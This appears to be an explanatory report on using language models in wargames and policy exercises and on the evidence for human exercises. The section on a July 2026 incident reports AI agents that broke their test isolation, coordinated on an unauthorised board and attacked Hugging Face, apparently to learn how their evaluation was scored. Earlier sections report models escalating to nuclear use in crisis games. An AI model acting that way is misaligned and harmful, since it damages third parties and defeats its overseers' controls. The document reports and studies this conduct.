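A fair comparison of one measure with its baseline in one future might need 116 runs, and few organisers could find enough officials to play them. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, needs only a description of the role and the situation to play a part. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, says that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for people. Organisers can also change one thing at a time, such as how much notice the Treaty's inspectors must give, and keep the rest of the briefing identical, whereas a human group replaying the crisis would remember the first run.

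### Player, adjudicator and analyst

A language model can play one seat in an exercise or all of them. *Playing the Adversary*, a 2026 report by NSI, describes an Arctic defence game in which an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The organisers had no Russian officials to compare it with, so they asked the attachés and outside experts on Russia whether its behaviour was plausible. These judges agreed with one another only in some areas. Models can also work alongside human players. In *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), an experiment the CIA published, six people each worked with AI agents that had a set temperament.

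A model can also adjudicate. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that one such system agreed with three human adjudicators about as well as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.89) on 500 rulings from 25 past wargames. It made 214 rulings an hour, compared with 15 to 22 for the human adjudicators. These figures come from the system's developers. If human adjudicators are guessing, a model that agrees with them could be wrong in the same way.

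The US Naval War College tried using AI for the analyst's job, which is to turn the record of a game into findings. It did so in Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed data from the game to an AI system, kept the system's findings apart from their own and compared the two. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk conclude that such tools are improving but "not yet sufficient to handle the complexity of wargame data". The tools can have difficulty identifying which of the players' decisions mattered. They also required more computers, specialists and space, so AI didn't make this game cheaper to run.

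### From role prompt to coded outcome

A test of the Treaty in Race with models in every seat could work like this.

1. The organisers write a role prompt for each player. A short one only names the actor. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, tell each model which actor it is and that it is "reasoning only from your own interests". A longer prompt adds aims, fears and past behaviour.
2. Each player receives the text of the Treaty, the description of Race and any secrets its side would know.
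3. Every turn, each player writes out its reasoning and chooses a move, either from a menu or in its own words.
4. A program with fixed rules, or another model, decides what happens and updates the situation.
5. After the last turn, a program counts the moves it recognises, such as "admit inspectors", and a model or a person codes the rest.
6. The organisers repeat the game many times, with and without the Treaty.

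If the models choose their moves from a menu, coding those moves is almost automatic, but the models can't try any trick that the designer didn't list. Freeform moves allow new tricks, but somebody has to interpret them, as with a transcript of human players.

### Models in nuclear crises

Much of the early work concerned war rather than regulation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne summarises both studies and notes that such studies usually involve a single decision, so players can't build a reputation.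 The 2024 models are long out of date, but few later studies have repeated the comparison with human players.

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The 21 games covered seven types of crisis and lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, a player assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

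| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Share of games in which the model used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives a higher figure for the same study, reporting that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The two figures are compatible because a game counts towards the 95% if either side used the weapons.

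No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those cases the accident rule had escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to the most extreme one. Someone who read only the final outcomes would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 had chosen all-out war in those two cases.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario. A model-run test of the Treaty would need to vary the deadline independently of the scenario.

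### What changed when Red had an objective

League and Dawson expected similar escalation when they put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, but there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

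Panda and Reddie attributed escalation to the models' training text, which contains a great deal about deterrence and coercion and relatively little about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives instead, but they say their experiment can't settle the question because they ran each version only a few times. If they had run the second and third versions three times each, for example, the three runs with the objective might have been the only ones to escalate. That would happen by chance one time in 20 if the objective made no difference and three of the six runs were going to escalate anyway.

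Comparing their results with Payne's is harder still, because the designs differ in at least two ways. Payne's players had goals and chose from a menu, while players in the first two versions of the other game had no assigned goals and wrote their own moves.

| | Menu of moves | Freeform moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned objective | Payne: nuclear use in nearly every game | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
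| No assigned objective | Neither study | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war |

The table suggests that models can escalate without a menu. It doesn't show whether a menu alone would cause escalation, because neither study tested the combination in the bottom left cell. To find out, researchers would have to play all four combinations many times with the same crisis and the same models. Repeating them with other models would help show how much depends on training. A group of human players with Red's objective would also be useful, since people might have used nuclear weapons too.

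Using language models makes it practical for organisers to test the Treaty under more than one objective. For example, State B could try to reach AGI first in some runs and only to keep up in others.

### GPS-Bench

Nobody can check these crisis games against a real nuclear war. Studies that use language models as players often check only whether the players' behaviour looks believable, as the Arctic game did. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, and Le and colleagues report that 15 of them judged the simulations only on whether they seemed plausible.

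Le and colleagues built GPS-Bench, released in September 2026, to compare such simulations with the public record. It contains the full text of 1,233 laws, rules and other policies on AI, some proposed and some in force. In 679 cases, people used cited evidence to code which actors a policy involved, what those actors did and how it affected them. A separate model labelled another 4,235 records, which served mainly as training material. The simulations could learn from policies dated before 2024 and had to make predictions about later ones. The benchmark scores three predictions:

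- whether the policy was adopted;
- which of 34 kinds of actor, such as insurers or start-ups, it materially affected;
- whether it helped or harmed each affected actor.

The mechanisms and longer chains of consequences that the simulations also produce go unscored.

Predicting whether a policy was adopted proved a poor test of political insight, because a rule based only on where the policy came from scored 0.86. The score averages accuracy on adopted and failed policies, so guessing earns 0.50. A model given a description of the policy scored 0.80, and 0.89 when it was also given the events leading up to the policy. Models given only the titles of American bills did little better than guessing.

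The two predictions about actors are scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Le and colleagues gave the same evidence to one model that considered all the actors together and to separate agents that each played one actor.

| | Trivial answer | One model, all actors | Agents answering alone | Agents revising after seeing the others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
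| Who is affected | about 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Helped or harmed | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The trivial answer in the first row marks every actor as affected, and its score reflects that a policy typically affected about five of the 34 actors. The separate agents barely beat it because they marked themselves as affected far too often. Three rounds of messages raised the agents' score for help or harm to 0.70, still below the single model's.

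Fine-tuning, which means further training on relevant examples, worked better than conversation. On a larger set of 1,331 pairs of policies and actors, a small fine-tuned model scored 0.85 at predicting whether a policy would help or harm an actor, while two much larger models without that training scored 0.56 and 0.67. A model produced some of the training and test labels, so the small model may partly have learned to match that model's labelling. When the test used only human labels, fine-tuning still raised the small model's score from 0.60 to 0.72.

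These scores concern a policy's effects on people. An exercise depends more on how people respond, and the models were much weaker at predicting that. In 2,466 cases, they had to choose an actor's public responses from 15 verbs such as "comply", "lobby" and "litigate", or say that the actor did nothing. The best score was 0.25, compared with 0.12 for answering "comply" every time. One model almost never recognised that an actor had stayed silent. According to League and Dawson, human players have a similar bias towards action. Still, a simulated regulator that responds to everything would make Reporting look faster than it is.

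Le and colleagues also tested a setup similar to a player and an adjudicator. One model described how an actor would respond to a policy, and another judged from that response whether the policy had helped or harmed the actor. The second model was right 62% of the time, the same as always giving the more common answer. Its task was narrower than an adjudicator's, but the result suggests that errors can build up even over two steps.

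Le and colleagues' simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports shows how much an instruction can change the results. In one version, ten agents sent each other 270 messages, and none changed its position. In another, 13 agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. An organiser could therefore make the Treaty look impossible or fairly easy by changing one sentence of the prompt.

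Longer role descriptions didn't reliably improve predictions of help or harm. Two models improved, but a third's score fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Examples of how comparable actors had fared under earlier policies gave steadier results, but the Treaty in Race has no such examples to draw on because no state has ever been in that position.

Even where records exist, a model may reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. Le and colleagues mainly used an old version of GPT-3.5 because its training data supposedly ended in September 2021. When asked about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it still got four right, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six. Newer models may reason better, but their training data is also more likely to include the outcomes. For a cleaner test, Le and colleagues have stored predictions for 68 pending measures to score after the current US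 Congress ends in January 2027.

### Searching two billion combinations

A model can also compare policies without playing any roles. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) studies three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed 31 actions against political manipulation, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. Each action can be included or left out, which gives 2³¹ possible packages, or about two billion.

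The model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a package were in force. A model adjusted to match public ratings then scored how severe the harm was and how many people it affected in both versions. Barnett and colleagues combined the improvement with their own cost estimates and the public's support for each action. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best packages so far, searched for packages with high combined scores. With equal weights, it chose only a few cheap and popular actions, but it chose many more when reducing harm counted most.

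This helps show how values affect a shortlist, and Barnett and colleagues state clearly that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. But the method includes nobody with a reason to evade a policy. A model told that publishers must disclose their use of AI can write a story in which they do. The Licence would probably score well on such a test, because the model can write a story in which no company thinks of splitting its training run.

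### What more runs fix

Repetition reduces sampling noise, the chance variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a model's bias. Suppose that real states would cheat on the Treaty 40% of the time, but a model playing them cheats 70% of the time. After ten runs, the margin of error is about 28 points, so the range around 70% almost includes the true figure. After 1,000 runs, the margin is about 3 points, but the estimate is still 30 points too high. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak 100 times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

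The formula for runs that share a facilitator applies here too. If runs of one model have a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 of them give about as much information as five independent runs, and adding more will never raise that above five. Using models from several companies can reveal some of the bias, though the models may share errors if they learned from similar text. Baseline runs wouldn't correct for a model that respects written rules more than real states do, because that error mainly affects the runs with the Treaty.

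Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who fight wars. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions wouldn't capture how odd people are. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but think this is worth studying because future leaders may make decisions together with AI systems. In Race, for example, a minister might ask a model whether State B is cheating. Organisers could test this by giving human players an AI adviser. If every government used the same adviser, it might push them all in the same direction. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of models playing a dispute over Greenland, raises this risk about advice from a single company's models.

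For the worked example, language models seem most useful before the human runs. If a model proposes hiding a data centre in a steelworks, an engineer can check the idea whether or not the model behaves as a minister would. Organisers can also use models to find out cheaply which details of the briefing change the result, then have people play the versions that matter most.

Before using models to estimate how often the Treaty would fail, researchers need to compare them with people. The Greenland study had no human players, but it proposes giving people the same roles and the same eight possible actions as a next step. RAND could do something similar by giving models the briefing from its Robot Insurgency exercise and comparing their discussions with those of the four human groups. It would need to use unpublished details, because the models may have been trained on the report.

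## Have exercises been right, and have they changed decisions?

Comparing language models with human players makes sense only if human players are a good guide to what happens outside the game. Supporters of exercises claim that they predict decisions, reveal weaknesses that later prove real, teach the players, and change policy. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an exercise can succeed at one and fail at the others. For example, a group could predict a rival's behaviour exactly and still have its advice ignored.

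### Role play as a forecast

The best evidence on how well exercises predict decisions comes from research on ordinary disputes. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommended having people act out a conflict and treating the decision they reach as a forecast. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared role-playing with unaided judgement and with game theorists' forecasts in six real conflicts. Some participants, mostly students, read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Others took roles and negotiated, often for about an hour, and their group's decision counted as its forecast. In a nurses' pay dispute, two people played managers and two played union negotiators. If they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept a mediator, played by a fifth person. Green also sent the material to 558 game theorists, who study strategic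 choices mathematically, and 21 of them returned forecasts.

The role-playing groups were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the people who only read the material 28%, compared with 27% for choosing at random.

Critics suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had chosen for their own predictions, and dropped one in which the opposing parties never interacted. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

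| Conflict | Chance | Judgement alone | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about investing in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
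| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria come close to war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others typically expected game theorists to get 50% right and role players 40%. Taking the most common decision across several role-play groups was also more accurate than relying on one group. That decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three.

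Interaction between role players seems to matter more than imagining the other side's position. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 other students to consider how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation. This didn't improve their forecasts, whereas groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Systematically comparing a conflict with similar past cases helped more than considering each party's view. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who did this beat chance but didn't beat the student role players.

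The experiments covered only eight conflicts, and Green couldn't show that these were representative. The game theorists worked unpaid, and there is no evidence that they built formal models, so Green tested game theorists more than game theory. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the biases in the first study favoured game theory. But Armstrong wasn't neutral, because he had collected much of the role-play data himself. He also wrote in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that in four decades of forecasting he had never seen another method bring such large improvements. In 2005, Green knew of no comparable research by anyone else, so replication by sceptics would be valuable.

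Deciding which forecasts were right also took some judgement. Green asked five people to rate how well each listed option matched what had happened. Most raters thought none of the options matched entirely for the nurses, the river dispute or the pay grade, and the first two are the conflicts in which role play did best. Green then compared the methods by how useful their forecasts would have been. Role play still came out ahead, with 6.6 out of 10 against 4.3 for the game theorists. Random choices would have scored 4.1.

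The list of options also helped the forecasters. For six of the eight conflicts, it was compiled after the conflict had ended. Players in an AI exercise have no such list, and what actually happens may be something no participant has thought of.

Avin and colleagues cite this research in support of role play about AI. It supports having rivals negotiate face to face, but it supports long games much less, because Green's groups forecast a single decision among a few parties and no umpire told them what happened next. If each forecast had a 62% chance of being right, four independent forecasts in a row would all be right only 15% of the time. For the Treaty, role play is probably most promising for narrow questions that several groups can act out separately, such as whether State B will admit inspectors this month.

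### Crimson Contagion

Finding a weakness is easier than forecasting a decision, because the weakness usually exists already. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza pandemic that starts in China. The main one took place in August and involved federal agencies, twelve states, hospitals and private companies. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die.

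In a draft report in October, the organisers described confusion about which federal agency was in charge. They found that the country couldn't quickly make enough masks, protective clothing and other medical supplies, and that states didn't know how to ask for what they needed. Officials were unsure how they could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry in an emergency. The health department lacked the money and the clear legal authority to lead the response.

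Much of this happened after Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020. Hospitals ran short of masks, and states bid against one another for supplies. Leadership of the response moved from the health department to a task force under the vice president, and in March the federal emergency agency took over coordinating the response.

The New York Times published the draft that month and presented it as an ignored warning. The White House replied that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on improving flu vaccines. But the president had signed that order in September 2019, before the draft existed, and it did little about masks or who was in charge. The first American case came only about three months after the draft, which was too little time to build factories. Officials could more reasonably have settled who was in charge and how states should request equipment,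 since neither needed much construction or money.

Crimson Contagion is strong evidence that an exercise can expose real faults, because its organisers recorded specific faults before the COVID-19 pandemic. It is weaker evidence that the exercise was necessary. The national stockpile had handed out most of its best masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them, so an auditor could have found the shortage by checking the inventory. The exercise also put little emphasis on the problem that did much of the early damage in 2020, the federal government's faulty test kits. People remember Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed, so it doesn't show how often exercises find real weaknesses. To measure that, researchers would have to follow up every finding from many exercises, including the warnings that came to nothing.

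### Millennium Challenge 2002

A sponsor can also steer an exercise towards the answer it wants. In 2002 the US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, which combined computer simulation with live troops to test new ideas about fast, networked warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red side, an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the American side, Blue, couldn't intercept them. Expecting an attack, he struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

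The organisers refloated the fleet and started again. This time they made Red switch on air-defence radars that Blue could then destroy, and stopped it from firing on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command in protest. Blue won, and the organisers announced that the exercise had validated their main ideas. The command later acknowledged in its final report that the limits on Red had, in effect, scripted the ending.

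The organisers had a reason to restart, since thousands of real troops were waiting to practise their part and couldn't do so if the fleet stayed sunk. Some defenders also argue that the simulation left the ships unrealistically exposed. These points could justify a second run, but they don't make it evidence that Blue's ideas worked against an opponent that was free to choose its own moves.

Organisers of an AI exercise would face similar pressure. Suppose State B hides a data centre in the first turn and the Treaty collapses in the morning, with 30 officials booked until the evening. The facilitator can reasonably have the inspectors find the data centre so that everyone can practise the later stages. The organisers should still report the first run as a failure and log any new limit on State B, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it.

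### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 had some features of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which AI agents turn out to be behind an unexplained cyberattack. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

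METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same month. The agents had been taking a test of their cyber abilities. About 1,200 of them were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

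| | Robot Insurgency | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unknown at first, then AI agents | Unknown at first, then AI agents |
| Time until attribution | A week | Nine days from the start of the attack, seven from its end |
| Target | Vehicles, robots, and water and power systems around the world | One company |
| Who controls the agents | Nobody | A developer that could move to contain them |
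| Communication between agents | None | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to learn how a test was scored, according to METR |

The delay is the most interesting match, but RAND wrote both the delay and the culprit into the scenario, so the players predicted neither. The players contributed decisions, such as whether to treat the attack as an act of war, and a break-in at one company did not test those decisions.

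These differences also matter for policy. RAND's players had asked for better ways to shut systems down, but in July the useful evidence was in a developer's own records, which suggests a need for rules on keeping logs and sharing them quickly. Defences against agents that coordinate may also need to differ from defences against agents that act alone, and a government that had prepared only for the scenario could have overlooked this.

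One resemblance between a scenario and a real event would be weak evidence even if it were closer. RAND's series had nine scenarios by autumn 2025. If each independently had a 10% chance of resembling some real event within a year, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. People can also easily choose the matching features after the event, and a critic who started from the agents' messages could conclude that the scenario was wrong.

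A fairer test would start with predictions written down in advance, for example that the victim would disclose an attack before the developer knew its agents were involved, or that attribution would take more than three days. Researchers could check these predictions against every later incident that met a fixed definition, and compare their accuracy with that of predictions by experts who had read the scenario without playing it.

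Drafters can also test measures directly against the incident. The red team's version of Reporting gives a company 72 hours from when it learns what its system has done. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, its deadline would have been 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The measure's own criterion is that a dangerous system should stop within seven days of the first harm, and that limit would have passed on 18 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack two days before then, which supports the red team's decision to make victims report as well. Victim reporting might not have been enough on its own, since somebody still had to connect the attack with OpenAI's agents.

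### What do players learn?

Intelligence Rising was designed mainly for teaching, so it is fairest to judge it by what players learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs can change a great deal, and that many players came to accept that AI could transform society, saw how rivals can frustrate a good plan, and took computer security more seriously. Avin and colleagues had earlier found that most players of the first version wanted to play again.

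These are only the facilitators' impressions, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, and clients had paid for some of the games. CSER describes a more careful evaluation, with surveys before and after play, observation during the game and assessments by facilitators. Lara Mani, who helped develop the game, has worked on the evaluation with colleagues, but their results don't appear to be public. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that a study based on surveys and interviews would follow "in due course".

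Other AI games have similar gaps. In December 2024 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences held a three-hour game called Age of Intelligence for 30 students and staff. The roles included great powers and technology companies, as well as an environmental activist and an investigative journalist who challenged them. The university then conducted a questionnaire and 11 interviews. These can show what people found memorable or difficult, which helps improve a game, but a change in knowledge is hard to measure without asking the same questions beforehand.

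Even with surveys before and after play, it can be hard to tell learning from persuasion. Intelligence Rising is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players who leave more worried have absorbed its message, whether or not it is correct. They may take security more seriously only because theft succeeds so often in the game. A better test would include questions whose answers don't depend on the game, such as which official can order a shutdown under existing law. Half of the volunteers could play while the others spent the same four hours reading and discussing the briefing. If the players still knew more three months later, the game itself would explain some of the difference.

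### Influence on laws, plans and companies

Documented cases of an AI exercise changing a law, a government plan or a company's policy are hard to find. Changes may have happened in private, since officials rarely explain where an idea came from and companies often keep such sessions confidential. But neither attendance by officials nor a recommendation in the organisers' report is evidence of influence. In March 2025, after more than five years of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI*, that he would like to show the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

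Real incidents have left a clearer record of changing decisions than exercises have. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The company was also worried about a new model's cyber abilities, so the attack may not have been the only cause.

An accurate exercise can also fail to persuade the people who commissioned it. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator. Contact Energy, a competitor, had its executives play the new companies' managers to find out how those companies would behave. The result differed so much from what the executives thought competitors should and would do that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the role play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

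This is one manager's recollection, and companies that ignored a bad forecast have less reason to talk about it. Still, it suggests that, as a precaution, the people in charge could write down before an exercise which results would make them change their plan, and what they would change. For Reporting, a minister might promise to extend the duty to hospitals if two out of three groups fail to notice an incident within a week. Six months after the exercise, anyone can check whether the new draft includes hospitals.
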